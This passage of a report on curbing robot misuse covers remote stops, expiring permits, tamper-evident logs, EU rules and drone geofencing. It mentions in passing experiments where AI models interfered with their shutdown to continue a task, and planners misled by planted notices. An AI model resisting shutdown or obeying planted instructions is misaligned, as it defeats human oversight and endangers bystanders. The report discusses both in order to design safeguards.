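The hospital could combine a one-hour permit with a signed stop command. The command would stop a connected robot within seconds, and a disconnected robot would stop within the hour, when its permit expired. In this example, only one network gap a month would interrupt legitimate work. But someone misusing the robot could keep it running for up to an hour by cutting its connection.

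A permit can also expire in stages. After a minute without renewal, the robot might finish its current delivery but accept no new one, and after ten minutes it might park. This would avoid interrupting most medicine rounds and would prevent a thief from using the robot for another job. It would not stop a robot already taking the morphine to the car park, because the robot would be allowed to finish its current delivery.

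### Jamming, old messages and mass shutdown

Someone misusing a robot that stops only on command can block that command with a jammer, a transmitter that drowns out other radio signals. If the robot instead stops when its permit runs out, anyone with a jammer outside the hospital can halt the medicine rounds by blocking its renewal. A wired connection at charging points helps if permits last for hours, but not if they last a minute.

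Drones show how hard it is to choose what a robot should do when it loses its control signal. Many consumer models fly back to their take-off point, but they need satellite positioning to do that. A jammer may block the satellite signal too, and the drone can then only hover or land where it is. A determined user can also control a drone without radio. Russian and Ukrainian forces have both flown attack drones controlled through a trailing optical fibre, so neither a jammer nor a stop command sent by radio can stop them.

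The signatures on old messages stay valid, so somebody could record a stop command and replay it to halt the same robot again, or replay an old permit to keep a revoked robot running. The unused number in each stop command and the random number in each permit request prevent this. The safety controller also has to measure elapsed time with a counter that the user can't turn back, or the user could extend a permit by changing the date.

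The worst failure would be a shutdown of every robot at once, the kind of power American officials feared in foreign hands. An intruder who controls the signing key can order one. Under a permit system, an intruder can cause one without the key by taking the permit service offline, and an ordinary outage would have the same effect. If 10,000 humanoids had to stop in mid-movement and succeeded as often as in Long and colleagues' simulation, about 360 would fall. That may be too high because many real robots would be standing still at the time, but some would be on stairs or carrying something heavy.

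Something similar happened with cars in 2010, when more than 100 drivers in Austin, Texas, found that their cars would not start or their horns would not stop. The dealer who sold the cars had fitted them with remote locks in case customers fell behind on payments. Police arrested a former employee, who had allegedly used a colleague's login to get into the system. The locks could not stop a car that was already running, so the intruder stranded people without causing crashes. This is a strong argument for remote controls that block a robot from starting, rather than stop it while it is running, wherever a slower control is good enough.

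A stop service can also limit the damage by capping the number of robots it will halt in an hour without a second person's approval. With a cap of 20, an intruder who goes unnoticed for two hours stops 40 robots instead of 10,000. The cap would also slow a maker with a good reason to stop the whole fleet, such as an attack spreading from robot to robot.

### Why the stop must bypass the AI planner

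A stop order should go to a safety controller that can override the planner, not to the planner as one more instruction. The planner may have crashed, may be following a notice planted to mislead it, or may treat "stop" as a remark by a passer-by. In some experiments, AI models have interfered with their shutdown mechanism to continue a task. Agility's separate safety computer is a sensible precaution because it can step in when the main control system has a bug or makes a bad decision.

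On a wheeled cart, the part below the planner can be as simple as a relay that applies the brakes. A humanoid needs software that keeps it balanced while it stops. In Long and colleagues' design, that software is a set of neural networks that sends speed commands to another network, which moves the legs. Engineers can keep the balancing software separate from the planner and ensure that no text or speech reaches it, but they cannot inspect it as they would a relay. Secure start-up must also protect this software, because an owner who replaces it can make the robot ignore every stop command.

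### Stolen tractors and a paintball gun

The best-known remote lock on stolen machines comes from the war in Ukraine. CNN reported on 1 May 2022 that Russian troops had taken 27 pieces of farm machinery, worth nearly $5 million, from a John Deere dealership in occupied Melitopol. Some of it ended up in Chechnya, more than 1,100 kilometres away, where the thieves found that they could not start the combine harvesters because somebody had locked them remotely. CNN's source, an unnamed local businessman, had tracked the machines by GPS. He said the thieves were looking for experts to bypass the lock, and that they could make some money even by selling the machines for parts.

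The lock put nobody in danger because it acted on parked machines, and it apparently kept the thieves from harvesting with them, but it did not bring the machines back. Doctorow, the critic of locked computers, objected that a company able to disable a looter's tractor can also disable a farmer's, and so can anyone who breaks into the company's systems. That August, a security researcher known as Sick Codes showed that a person with physical access could take full control of the touchscreen computer in a Deere tractor. This suggests that a thief with enough time alone with the machine has a fair chance of getting around the start lock, though Sick Codes did not demonstrate a way to do so.

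MSCHF's paintball project of February 2021 tested a maker's control over a robot used by its owner rather than by a thief. Boston Dynamics condemned the armed Spot several days before the event, so it had time to use even the slowest shutdown design, which prevents a robot from starting. Nobody has confirmed that Boston Dynamics used any form of remote control over the robot.

Being able to refuse to renew a software licence was of little use here, because it cannot stop something planned for next week if the next renewal is months away. Boston Dynamics also knew about the gun only because MSCHF advertised it. If someone arms a robot in private, the key holder won't know to send a stop command, however fast that command works.

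### The EU's rule on remote supervision

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), on the safety of machinery, will apply from 20 January 2027. Where relevant, it requires autonomous mobile machines to have a "supervisory function" that sends information and alerts from the machine to a supervisor elsewhere. The supervisor may use this function only to stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state. The function must allow these actions only when the supervisor can see the machine's surroundings, directly or through cameras, and the machine's protective devices are working. If the function is not active, the machine must be unable to operate.

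An intruder who took over such a function could halt a robot or start it at a bad time, but could not drive it around the building. The robot's control system must also keep performing its safety functions, such as detecting people, when the supervisor gives an order.

For machines under direct remote control, the regulation comes close to requiring an expiring permit. They must stop automatically if they detect no validation signal "within a specified time". The regulation does not set that time, so each maker has to weigh how long a revoked robot could keep running against how often a lost signal would interrupt a legitimate user. Other provisions deal with the dangers of stopping. A lost network connection must not lead to a hazardous situation, and a machine must not drop what it is holding when the power or the connection fails. An emergency stop must work as quickly as possible without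 creating additional risks.

Legislators amended the regulation in July 2026 as part of a package on AI rules, but it still applies from January 2027. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French body that follows workplace safety, explains that the EU will move its requirements for high-risk AI in machines into the machinery rules by 2 August 2028. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* reproduces the amendments, and none of them alters the supervisory function.

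The rule has limits as a control on misuse. It requires control systems to withstand foreseeable malicious attempts by "third parties", which covers intruders but not owners. It does not give the maker or the state control of the remote stop, and the supervisor who has it may well be the owner's employee. The rule also excludes aircraft, many household appliances, machines designed for military or police purposes, and machines built for temporary research use in laboratories. It would probably cover the hospital's delivery robot if the hospital were in the EU.

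### A stop for the person standing next to the robot

When a robot is used to assault someone, the person with the best chance of stopping it is usually close by and has no login. A stop button on the robot needs no login or network, and a jammer cannot block it. The EU regulation requires most machines to have an emergency stop that people can see and reach quickly, with an exception where it would not reduce the risk. Releasing the button must not restart the machine.

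A bystander may have to step within reach of a moving arm to press the stop button. Pranksters can press it too, and a thief could use it to halt a robot before loading it into a van. The hospital could reasonably let anyone stop the robot but require a staff login to restart it, and keep the medicine compartment locked while the robot is stopped. A child could still delay a delivery, but a nurse could clear the stop in a few seconds.

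One maker has published its robot's weak points. ChinaTechNews' *Terrifying Rescue Robot Comes With Instructions To 'Kill It'* (2026), which carries a Newsweek report, describes ThreeHalves, a rescue robot that the Californian company Satyress is developing for wildfires and disaster zones. It stands more than six feet tall and has four legs, a humanoid upper body and attachments that include chainsaws. Satyress says that the robot's brakes and pin locks immobilise it if a system fails, and that a person can stop it by piercing its shared air reservoirs. The company also tells people where to go to get away from the robot, saying that an ordinary American doorway would slow it down considerably and that it cannot turn around in some narrow hallways. Larger horns on the robot can keep it out of pedestrian doors altogether.

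Few people could get close enough to a machine carrying a chainsaw to pierce its tank, and the article mentions no test of the method. Some people online suspect ThreeHalves is an art project. The advice about doorways is more useful because a bystander can follow it by running away. It also applies no matter who controls the robot, and no software update can make it obsolete.

### Which misusers a stop would catch

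A remote stop works best against theft. If a thief takes the hospital's robot out of range of its network, the robot loses contact with the permit service and soon parks itself. The lock removes most of the robot's value unless the thief can replace its computer, which would also defeat a refusal to start. The hospital still loses the robot, but the lock keeps it from moving around other people.

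A remote stop helps against a porter with a valid login only if somebody notices the misuse quickly enough. The ward sister may find out about the morphine in time to send a stop command. A nurse could film a patient in a bathroom in a minute with no outward sign, so a stop would probably come too late. Planted instructions are often easier to spot, because staff can see the robot heading for the wrong ward. Any of them could press the stop button, and a stop that bypasses the planner would work even while the planner is following the false notice.

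An intruder who takes over a robot through a flaw in its wireless connection may still be unable to prevent a stop if the safety controller receives its orders separately. If the intruder controls the stop service itself, the hospital cannot rely on any remote design, because the intruder can renew permits and suppress stop commands. Staff then need the button on the robot, or a wall switch that cuts off the robots' network so that their short-lived permits expire.

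An owner can defeat a signed stop command by disconnecting the robot's antenna. An expiring permit is much harder to defeat, because the owner has to replace the software or hardware that counts down the time. A permit restrains the owner only if somebody else issues it, and every honest owner then depends on that issuer's servers each day to keep a robot working.

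## Can a log be trusted after misuse, and what does keeping it cost?

Once somebody has stopped the robot, investigators still have to find out who was responsible for the misuse. A log helps them only if the robot recorded the relevant events accurately and nobody has secretly changed the records since. Cryptography can reveal later changes very reliably, but it does little about records that were false when the robot wrote them.

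### What an investigator needs to know

Suppose a box of morphine disappears from the hospital, and a porter denies sending the robot to the car park with it. An investigator would have six questions, and the answers come from different parts of the system.

| Question | Record that would answer it | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Who gave the order? | Account, tablet and signed mission | Tablet and cloud service |
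| What did the planner propose? | Each planned step and the information behind it | AI planner |
| What did the robot refuse? | Blocked actions, with reasons | Safety gate |
| What did the motors do? | Commanded and measured movements | Motor controller |
| Where and when did it happen? | Estimated positions, and times from a clock that users cannot reset | Navigation software |
| Which software was running? | Versions and hashes of the programs | Secure start-up |

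Refused commands can be evidence of intent, though they are easy to overlook because the robot didn't move. If the safety gate blocked three attempts to send opioids to the car park before a fourth order got through, the porter can hardly claim it was a mistake. Comparing layers of the log can also help show how the robot was controlled. In Cologne, a stream of joystick commands that matched the robot's movements would suggest live steering, while a single command followed by a long routine would suggest that somebody had programmed the movements in advance.

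Software records can miss physical changes to a robot. A person could tape a knife to the gripper without changing a line of code, so the investigator has to examine the machine too. Yang and colleagues list hardware auditing among the requirements that have no counterpart in purely digital AI.

### A chain of three records

A tamper-evident log usually starts with a hash chain. The robot calculates each record's fingerprint from the record itself and the fingerprint before it:

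h_i = H(h_(i−1), e_i).

Here e_i is record number i, H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and h_0 is a fixed starting value. AuthGuard-R's log links its records in this way.

In the morphine case, the robot writes three records to its log. The porter later changes the destination in record 2 from "car park" to "ward 4". An examiner then recalculates the fingerprints. The fingerprints shown here are invented and shortened to four characters.

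| Record | Original contents | Stored fingerprint | Recalculated after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 02:10, porter 12 logs in | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | 02:11, morphine to car park | a93f | 20d8 |
| 3 | 02:16, compartment opens | 51b6 | e47a |

The mismatch at record 2 exposes the change. If the porter replaces the stored a93f with 20d8, record 2 passes the check but record 3 fails, because its fingerprint depends on a93f. So the porter has to replace record 3's fingerprint, 51b6, as well. The chain is then consistent, and the examiner can detect the forgery only by comparing the last fingerprint with a copy of 51b6 kept elsewhere.

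A hash chain alone therefore does not reveal a change if the person who made it recalculates every fingerprint from that point on, which takes a computer a fraction of a second for a short log. It also doesn't reveal deletions from the end of the log, because if the porter removes record 3, records 1 and 2 still match. Finally, it accepts false entries. If the porter used a tablet where a nurse was still logged in, the robot would record the nurse's name, and the chain would protect that wrong name from later changes.

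### Keys that the robot erases

To prevent rewriting, engineers can add a secret key that changes after every record. Somebody who steals today's key then cannot use it to forge yesterday's records. Bellare and Yee (2001) called this property forward security and analyzed it mathematically in *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography*.

In 1998 Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, described a practical version. Applied to a robot, it starts with a secret key, A_0, that the robot shares with a trusted computer elsewhere. For record j, the robot does the following:

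1. It calculates the fingerprint h_j, as in an ordinary chain.
2. It combines h_j with the current key, A_j, to produce a tag that nobody could produce without the key.
3. It calculates the next key, A_(j+1) = H(A_j), and erases A_j.

Because a hash function works in only one direction, an intruder who takes over after record 500 finds A_501 but cannot calculate A_500 from it. The intruder therefore cannot forge the first 500 records. The trusted computer can still check them all, because it can calculate every key from A_0. But an intruder who gets in before the robot erases A_500 can forge record 500 too.

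Schneier and Kelsey acknowledged that after a takeover, the machine will write whatever the intruder wants. Cryptography cannot prevent anyone from deleting earlier records. It can only reveal the deletion once the machine next contacts the trusted computer. Their design includes a closing record that an intruder cannot forge for an earlier point in the log, so a log without one is suspect.

Some later systems save a tag beside each record, which lets an intruder delete the latest records and put back an older tag to match. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) describes Nitro, a logging system for ordinary computers that prevents this. Nitro keeps one running tag that covers the whole log, and it encrypts the copies it occasionally saves. An examiner can use those copies to narrow down where the tampering happened. In the researchers' tests, Nitro lost almost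 no records under heavy load, while other logging systems lost between 31% and 98%. A robot's computer may be at its busiest during a struggle with a person, so a system that drops records under load could lose the ones investigators need most.

All these methods assume that the machine was uncompromised when the log began. An owner who controls the robot from the first day could copy the key A_0 before the first record and rewrite the entire log years later. If the owner also owns the trusted computer, they don't even need to copy the key.

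### Copies elsewhere and shorter proofs

The robot can protect the log by sending its latest fingerprint to someone outside the building. A SHA-256 fingerprint is 32 bytes, so sending one every minute uses about 46 KB a day. The porter can then rewrite only what the robot has recorded since it last sent a fingerprint without being detected. The recipient learns practically nothing about patients from the fingerprints. But a fingerprint can only show that the log has changed, so the hospital needs a full copy to recover the original.

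Machines can also store fingerprints of one another's logs, as Schneier and Kelsey proposed. If the hospital's ten robots exchanged fingerprints at the charging station and recorded them in their own logs, a porter who rewrote one robot's log would have to rewrite the others' as well to hide the change.

To check a record in a hash chain, an examiner may have to work through millions of others. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), Crosby and Wallach arranged the fingerprints in a tree instead. The computer hashes the records' fingerprints in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single fingerprint covers the whole log. To prove that a record belongs to a log of eight, the computer needs to supply only three other fingerprints, one for each level. Doubling the log adds one level, so a log of 80 million records has about 27. In their tests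 on a log of that size, a proof for one randomly chosen record took 3 KB, compared with 800 MB for a hash chain. Another short proof can show that today's log only adds to yesterday's.

With a hash tree, the hospital could give police the record of one order and prove that it belongs to the log, without revealing a month of other patients' deliveries. Someone still has to request proofs regularly because, as Crosby and Wallach point out, tampering goes undetected in a log that nobody examines.

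### A recorder that the main computer cannot erase

Separate hardware can prevent deletion as well as reveal it. For *HARDLOG*, Ahmad, Lee and Peinado (2022) built a recorder from a small development board and connected it to a computer by USB. The recorder accepts new records but does not let the main computer alter or delete old ones. *HARDLOG* cites a finding that analysts saw signs of log tampering in 72% of the attacks they investigated, so the problem is common on ordinary computers.

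Sending every record separately would slow the main computer too much. In tests of HARDLOG, large batches moved up to 78 times faster than small messages. HARDLOG therefore makes the computer wait only before rare, critical events, such as starting a program or changing permissions, until the recorder has every record up to that point. It sends other records within 15 milliseconds. The average slowdown was 6.3% across a range of software, including the Firefox browser and a web server.

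Fifteen milliseconds may still be too long, since a simple attack can tamper with a log in about five. HARDLOG also remains a prototype, and Microsoft's public copy of its code, *Hardlog*, has been read-only since August 2025.

Ahmad and colleagues did not test their recorder on a robot. A 6.3% slowdown might not matter to a planner that takes a second to choose its next step, but it could matter to software that has only a few milliseconds for each correction to keep a humanoid balanced. They also excluded physical attacks, and a misuser with access to the robot's hardware can unplug the recorder. The maker could prevent the robot from moving without a working recorder, but then a faulty one would halt the medicine round.

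According to Ahmad and colleagues, systems that only detect tampering often raise false alarms after an ordinary crash, because the computer stops before saving its latest records or tags. Robots fall over and run out of battery, so investigators should not treat every broken log as proof of guilt.

### From flight recorders to the ethical black box

In 2017 Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder, which they called an ethical black box. According to *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), a flight recorder typically holds 17 to 25 hours of data, but a car's recorder as little as 30 seconds.

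*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turned the proposal into a draft standard. Data flows only from the robot into the box, so the box cannot interfere with the robot's movements. The draft suggests recording motor and short-range sensor data every two seconds, a camera picture about every ten seconds, and commands as they arrive. A record can also include the robot's decision and the reason for it. When the memory is full, new records overwrite the oldest.

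This design suits accidents better than misuse. An arm could strike someone and pull back between two records taken two seconds apart. The log has a field for the text of a command but none for the person who gave it, although makers can add fields. Someone could leave the robot running until the box overwrites the evidence. The draft specifies a non-cryptographic checksum, which catches accidental errors but not deliberate changes, because anyone who edits a record can calculate a new checksum. A maker would have to add a hash chain or something similar to make the box tamper-evident.

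*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes how the project tested such a box in a mock accident at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory in February 2024. The robot was an exoskeleton, a powered frame that a worker wears on the arms, and the recording box was designed to log twelve values a second. In the scenario, two warehouse workers, Paul and Mike, got into a scuffle. Mike fell and accused Paul of using the exoskeleton's strength to push him over. Later, while Paul was working alone, a box fell on his face. Two volunteer investigators who had seen none of this interviewed the people involved and studied the data.

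They concluded with high confidence that the box fell because the exoskeleton lost power, since all the recorded values dropped to zero at that moment. But they could not establish whether Paul had pushed Mike. The data showed no movement of the exoskeleton's arms at the time, which supported Paul, but a fault that day had kept the muscle sensors' readings out of the log. The team had planned the power cut but not the sensor fault, which makes the uncertainty about the scuffle a realistic result. Still, a single trial is little evidence of how often a log could settle an accusation of deliberate harm.

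The investigators also learned that zeros are ambiguous, since a broken recorder might produce them too. Winfield and colleagues recommended a regular "heartbeat" record to show that the robot is on and working. The investigators had trouble interpreting the sensor data without an expert on exoskeletons, and they warned that a log can be persuasive but incomplete. Such a log could also mislead a court, especially if only the maker can explain the data.

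### Recording duties in China and the EU

On 16 June 2026 a Chinese state-backed innovation centre for humanoid robots announced a black-box scheme at an industry conference in Zhangjiang, Shanghai. Chen Yukang's report in the Securities Times lists it as one of three core technical schemes, along with the 29-character identity code and an electronic fence. Its Chinese name includes "U-shield", the usual term for the USB security keys that bank customers use to approve payments, which suggests a recorder combined with a hardware key. Chen doesn't specify what the box records, how long it keeps the data or who can read it. The nine mandatory standards that MIIT proposed in December also cover data recording.

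The EU's machinery regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires a machine to collect evidence of any intervention in its software, legitimate or not. A log of interventions and of new versions of the safety software must remain available for five years after each upload. If the control system can change its own behaviour through learning, the machine must also record data on its safety software's decisions, and those data must remain available for one year.

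These records could show that someone had replaced the safety gate with an altered version, but they would not show who sent the morphine to the car park, because the regulation does not require a machine to record its operators or their orders. It also limits the purpose of the five-year log and the decision data to demonstrating the machine's compliance when a national authority makes a reasoned request. It does not specify a hash chain or any other method of making the records tamper-evident.

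The EU's AI Act goes further for systems it classes as high-risk. These systems must record events automatically, and the companies that supply or use them must generally keep any logs they control for at least six months. In 2026 the EU postponed these duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026.

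Machines will be covered by separate rules. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a press release on the final vote in June, lists "no overlapping rules for machinery product safety" among the main changes. The machinery rules may not include the AI requirements until August 2028, so for well over a year a new hospital robot may have to record changes to its software but not keep the kind of event log that the AI Act requires.

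### How much there is to store

A humanoid with 30 joints might record the position, speed and force of each one 50 times a second. At 4 bytes per value, that is 30 × 3 × 4 × 50 = 18,000 bytes a second, or about 65 MB an hour. A single camera at 4 megabits a second adds 1.8 GB an hour, nearly 28 times as much. The table extends these rates to a year of continuous work and includes an assumed 1,000 records a day, of 1 KB each, about orders, plans and refusals.

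| What the robot keeps | Per hour | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Orders, plans and refusals | 42 KB | 365 MB |
| Joint data | 65 MB | 570 GB |
| Video from one camera | 1.8 GB | 15.8 TB |

Making these records tamper-evident adds little data. Storing a 32-byte fingerprint with every set of joint readings increases the joint data by about 9%. Storing one fingerprint a second increases it by only 0.2%, but a power cut could then leave the last second of readings unprotected.

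The evidence that would identify the porter also takes the least space, and a year of it fits on a memory card. Video needs much more storage and bandwidth. Ten robots sending it continuously to a server would use 40 megabits a second of the hospital's wireless network. To save space, a robot could hold its video in a short loop and preserve it only after an emergency stop, a refused action or a hard collision. But if a nurse used the robot to film a patient in a bathroom, none of those events would occur, and the robot would soon overwrite the video. It would be better to record that the camera was on, who ordered it and where the video went. Such a record takes a few hundred bytes and doesn't add another picture of the patient.

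### Patients, workers and the police

A delivery robot's log can reveal private information even without video. If the robot takes a particular drug to a particular bed every evening, anyone who reads the log can guess what is wrong with the patient. In a home, the same kind of log could show when people sleep, who visits and when the house is empty. Surve and colleagues describe Pepper, a humanoid that greets customers, as a significant privacy risk because it combines facial recognition with a network connection. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) noted that researchers still had to work out what an ethical black box should record, how often and over what period, and how to keep the data private.

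Sending copies of a log elsewhere makes it harder to falsify but gives more people a chance to leak it. In 2022 MIT Technology Review reported that pictures from test versions of the Roomba robot vacuum, including one of a woman on the toilet, had ended up in online groups. Contract workers who labelled the images for AI training had shared them, so the leak did not require hacking the robot.

Designers can reduce this risk without giving up the evidence. In Schneier and Kelsey's system, each type of record has its own encryption keys, so an auditor could read the software versions without seeing any medicine orders. With Crosby and Wallach's tree, a hospital could delete old records under an agreed rule and prove that it had deleted nothing else. European data protection law requires organisations to collect only the personal data they need and keep it no longer than necessary. Yang and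 colleagues think this principle, called data minimisation, applies to robots' logs largely unchanged.

Hospital managers could also use named orders to check on their staff. In 2023 France's data protection authority fined Amazon's French warehouse company for monitoring staff too closely through their handheld scanners, which registered pauses of ten minutes or more. A hospital could promise to use its log only to investigate incidents, but porters would have to trust managers to keep that promise. It could also encrypt the names and split the key between a manager and a staff representative, so that neither could read them alone. From December 2027, a hospital that used AI to monitor and evaluate workers through its robot logs would take on extra duties under the AI Act, which classes that use as high-risk.

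In 2023 the news site 404 Media reported that Serve Robotics, which delivers food in Los Angeles, had given police footage from one of its robots after two men tried to steal it. The footage helped solve the crime, and the men were convicted, but the robot's cameras also film everyone else on the pavement without their consent. If the maker stores a full copy of the log, police can ask the maker for it, and the owner may never find out. Storing only cryptographic fingerprints of the log would prevent this, because the recordings can't be read from them.

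### Do people behave better when a robot keeps a log?

Nobody has measured whether logs deter people from misusing robots, so the evidence has to come from other kinds of recording. Wouters and Bos reported in 2000 that vehicle fleets in Belgium and the Netherlands had about 20% fewer accidents after their owners fitted data recorders. The drivers knew about the recorders, but the result mainly concerns careless driving by employees. In 2019, Piza, Welsh and colleagues reviewed forty years of research on surveillance cameras and found that crime fell by an average of 13%. The effect was clearest in car parks, and there was no significant effect on violent crime.

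A hospital trial is closer to the case of a porter with a valid login. In 2022 Nick Culbertson and two colleagues reported that, among employees who had opened patients' records without a good reason, about 2% of those warned by email did it again, compared with 40% of those who were not warned. Culbertson ran a company that sells this kind of monitoring, which is a reason for some caution, but the difference is very large. The hospital's computers had logged both groups, so the change in behaviour came from learning that somebody was reading the log rather than from logging alone.

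A hospital that wants to deter its porters from misusing robots should therefore review robot orders regularly and tell staff that it does, although this means more surveillance. The alleged livestream in Cologne suggests that even these steps might not deter people who act on impulse or do not care about being seen.

### What the log would show about each misuser

A log works best against an authorised operator, such as the porter, who can give orders but cannot change the robot's software. It would contain the porter's user account, the signed mission and the trip to the car park. The medicine cabinet and the lift may have records that confirm these events. If the porter claimed that somebody else had used the login, the hospital would need the badge reader's records or a witness.

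An investigator who assumes that an account's owner gave every command sent from it could accuse a nurse whose unlocked tablet a visitor picked up. Someone who steals the robot also has the recorder and can destroy it. Only the records the robot sent elsewhere before it lost contact would then survive, though they may include its last position.

When an intruder breaks in remotely, erasing keys from the robot can protect the records of the break-in that the robot wrote before it lost control. Investigators should distrust everything recorded after that point. The robot would also record an intruder's orders as genuine if they were signed through the cloud service. The hospital therefore needs a separate log kept by the service, preferably one that the service's administrators cannot alter.

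If a planted notice misled the robot's planner, the log can show that the nurse who gave the original order was not to blame, as long as the robot saved the notice's text and labelled it as coming from the camera. The log won't show who put up the notice.

An owner can switch off the log, replace the recorder or throw it away, and a missing log proves little unless the law required one. A log is reliable evidence against its owner only if someone else seals the recorder or receives the log's fingerprints from the day of sale. Many owners might accept sending fingerprints more readily than a remote stop, because the recipient can't read the log or control the robot.

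## Do location limits reduce misuse?

A log can show afterwards that the hospital's robot took morphine to the car park, while a geofence uses the same position estimate to stop the robot on the way. Location limits probably prevent many careless trips, and they can restrain people who cannot change the robot's software. There is little evidence that they stop anyone who plans a crime. The longest trial, on consumer drones, ran for more than eleven years, but nobody appears to have measured its effect properly.

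### How a geofence works

To enforce a location limit, a robot must first determine its position. Outdoors, it usually does this from satellite signals, to within a few metres under an open sky. Its software then checks whether that position is inside a stored boundary, typically a polygon saved as a list of corners. One common method is to draw a line from the robot to a point far outside the boundary and count how many times the line crosses it. The robot is inside if the count is odd and outside if it is even. A drone's boundary also needs a height, and some zones apply only at certain times.

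The maker then has to choose what the robot does at the boundary. A warning barely inconveniences honest users, but anybody can ignore it. Refusing to start is physically safe because the robot is standing still, but it does not prevent a robot that starts outside a forbidden zone from traveling in. That robot has to stop at the boundary or turn back, and a drone that stops by hovering will eventually run out of battery.

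It is hard to decide what a robot should do when it can't determine its position. If the software treats an unknown position as forbidden, the robot may stop every time it loses its position in a lift. Treating an unknown position as permitted avoids this, but the location limit then stops working whenever the positioning signals are lost.

### Braking before the line

A robot that starts to brake at the boundary will overshoot it. It has to start at a distance

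d = v t + v²/(2a) + e

from the line, where v is its speed, t the delay before the brakes act, a the rate at which it slows down and e the largest error expected in its position. During the delay it covers v t. Braking then takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, which gives the second term.

| | Ground robot | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 1.5 m/s | 15 m/s |
| Delay | 0.5 s | 0.5 s |
| Braking | 1 m/s² | 5 m/s² |
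| Distance covered during the delay | 0.75 m | 7.5 m |
| Distance covered while braking | 1.1 m | 22.5 m |
| Position error | 0.5 m | 5 m |
| **Margin needed** | **about 2.4 m** | **35 m** |

Honest users lose the space inside the margin. Suppose a surveyor may fly this drone only above a building site 100 metres square. With a margin of 35 metres on every side, the drone can fly at full speed only in the central 30 by 30 metres, which is 9% of the site. At 5 m/s the margin shrinks to 10 metres and the usable share rises to 64%. A good fence therefore slows the drone as it approaches the line, so that it can work closer to the edge. Slowing down does not reduce the position error, however, which makes up most of the margin at low speeds.

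### Why indoor robots need maps or beacons

Roofs and concrete floors weaken satellite signals so much that the position error can be wider than a hospital corridor. Satellite coordinates also can't distinguish ward 4 from the ward directly above it unless the height is accurate. An indoor robot therefore usually locates itself by comparing what its cameras or laser scanner detect with a stored map, and by counting wheel turns between comparisons. A hospital can also install radio beacons so the robot can measure its distance from several of them, or put markers on the walls for it to read.

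Beacons cost money to install and maintain. Maps go out of date. For example, a corridor may no longer match the robot's map once beds are parked in it.

A false position signal defeats any of these fences, because the software then checks the boundary against the wrong position. Anyone who can alter the software can also remove the boundary. Designers can make both attacks harder. A robot can compare several sensors and discount a satellite position that jumps three kilometres while its wheels are still, and secure start-up can protect the program that checks the boundary. Neither measure helps much against an owner who replaces the computer.

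### DJI's enforced zones, 2013 to 2025

DJI voluntarily began building no-fly zones into its drones in 2013. By one estimate it has 90% of the world's consumer drone market, so its choice affected most pilots. According to Fortune (2015), a drone compared its GPS position with a map, warned the pilot through an app and would not fly into a restricted area. In 2015 DJI also blocked flights around Washington after several incidents, including the crash of a DJI Phantom on the White House grounds. The following year it added temporary zones around wildfires (DRONELIFE, 2016).

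Hunterbrook's *China's DJI, World's Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports* explains how the strictest zones worked. A drone inside one would not take off, and a drone that reached the edge slowed down and hovered. If a drone got in anyway, it landed automatically. The pilot could not make it climb but could steer it sideways to avoid people on the ground.

People with a good reason to fly could ask for an exception. In less sensitive zones they could unlock the drone themselves through a verified account, but at airports and similar sites they had to apply to DJI. According to DroneXL (2025), the company kept staff available around the clock to handle these requests.

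On 13 January 2025, DJI turned its restricted zones in the United States into "enhanced warning zones". The app still alerts a pilot who flies near an airport, but the drone's software no longer blocks the flight. DJI had made the same change in Britain, Belgium, Germany and France in January 2024, and in Estonia, Finland and Luxembourg that June (DJI, 2025). It extended the change to the remaining EU countries in January 2025.

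Besides the principle that operators are responsible for their own flights, DJI gave practical reasons. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can approve many flights near airports instantly through an automated system, but pilots then had to wait for DJI to review a second application by hand. DJI's zones around airports followed an international template and did not always match the FAA's. The company also said that Remote ID, the signal drones now broadcast to identify themselves, was a better tool for the authorities. It denied that politics had played any part and, according to DroneXL, that saving money was a main reason.

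DJI added that the system had always been "an educational - not an enforcement - tool". That is hard to reconcile with the system stopping drones from taking off, but it does fit the purpose DJI later gave for launching it, which was to prevent pilots from entering restricted airspace unintentionally.

Brendan Schulman, who led the development of the 2015 version as DJI's head of policy, became one of the critics. He called the change "a remarkable shift in drone safety strategy with a potentially enormous impact" in The Verge's *DJI will no longer stop drones from flying over airports*. The critics' main reply to DJI is that geofencing can prevent a flight, whereas Remote ID helps police afterwards. Hobbyists in the United States also don't have to use Remote ID on drones of 250 grams or less, and it helps only if someone is receiving the signal.

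Penalties are also rare compared with the number of reports. In an announcement about its stricter enforcement, the FAA listed fines of $1,771 to $36,770 for 18 drone operations from 2023 to 2025. Pilots and others reported more than 1,600 drone sightings near airports in 2024 alone.

The FAA told Hunterbrook and The Verge that it does not require geofencing from manufacturers. DJI was therefore free to issue one update removing a limit that airports and prisons may have come to rely on. A manufacturer can withdraw any voluntary limit, which is a serious weakness even if the limit works well.

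### What the incident counts can and cannot show

When DJI stopped enforcing its location limits in the United States, it said similar changes in the EU had produced "no evidence of increased risk", but it gave no figures. Several organisations publish counts that cover the months before or after the change.

ABC7 New York's *7 On Your Side investigates increase in drone sightings near NYC airports* (2026) gives the FAA's totals. The quarterly numbers come from Magill's *FAA Data Shows Drone Sightings Near Airports Nearly Doubled in Second Quarter* (2026), and subtracting them from the 2025 total gives the figure for the first half of that year. *Record Drone Sightings Forced Wildfire Airspace Shutdowns Last Year* (2026) reports the US Forest Service's wildfire figures. AVweb's *Ag Aircraft Drone Encounters Increased In 2025 Season* (2026) has a survey of crop-spraying operators, and *Mehr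 Drohnensichtungen an deutschen Flughäfen* (2026) reports the German air traffic controllers' count.

| What people reported | Earlier | Later | Change |
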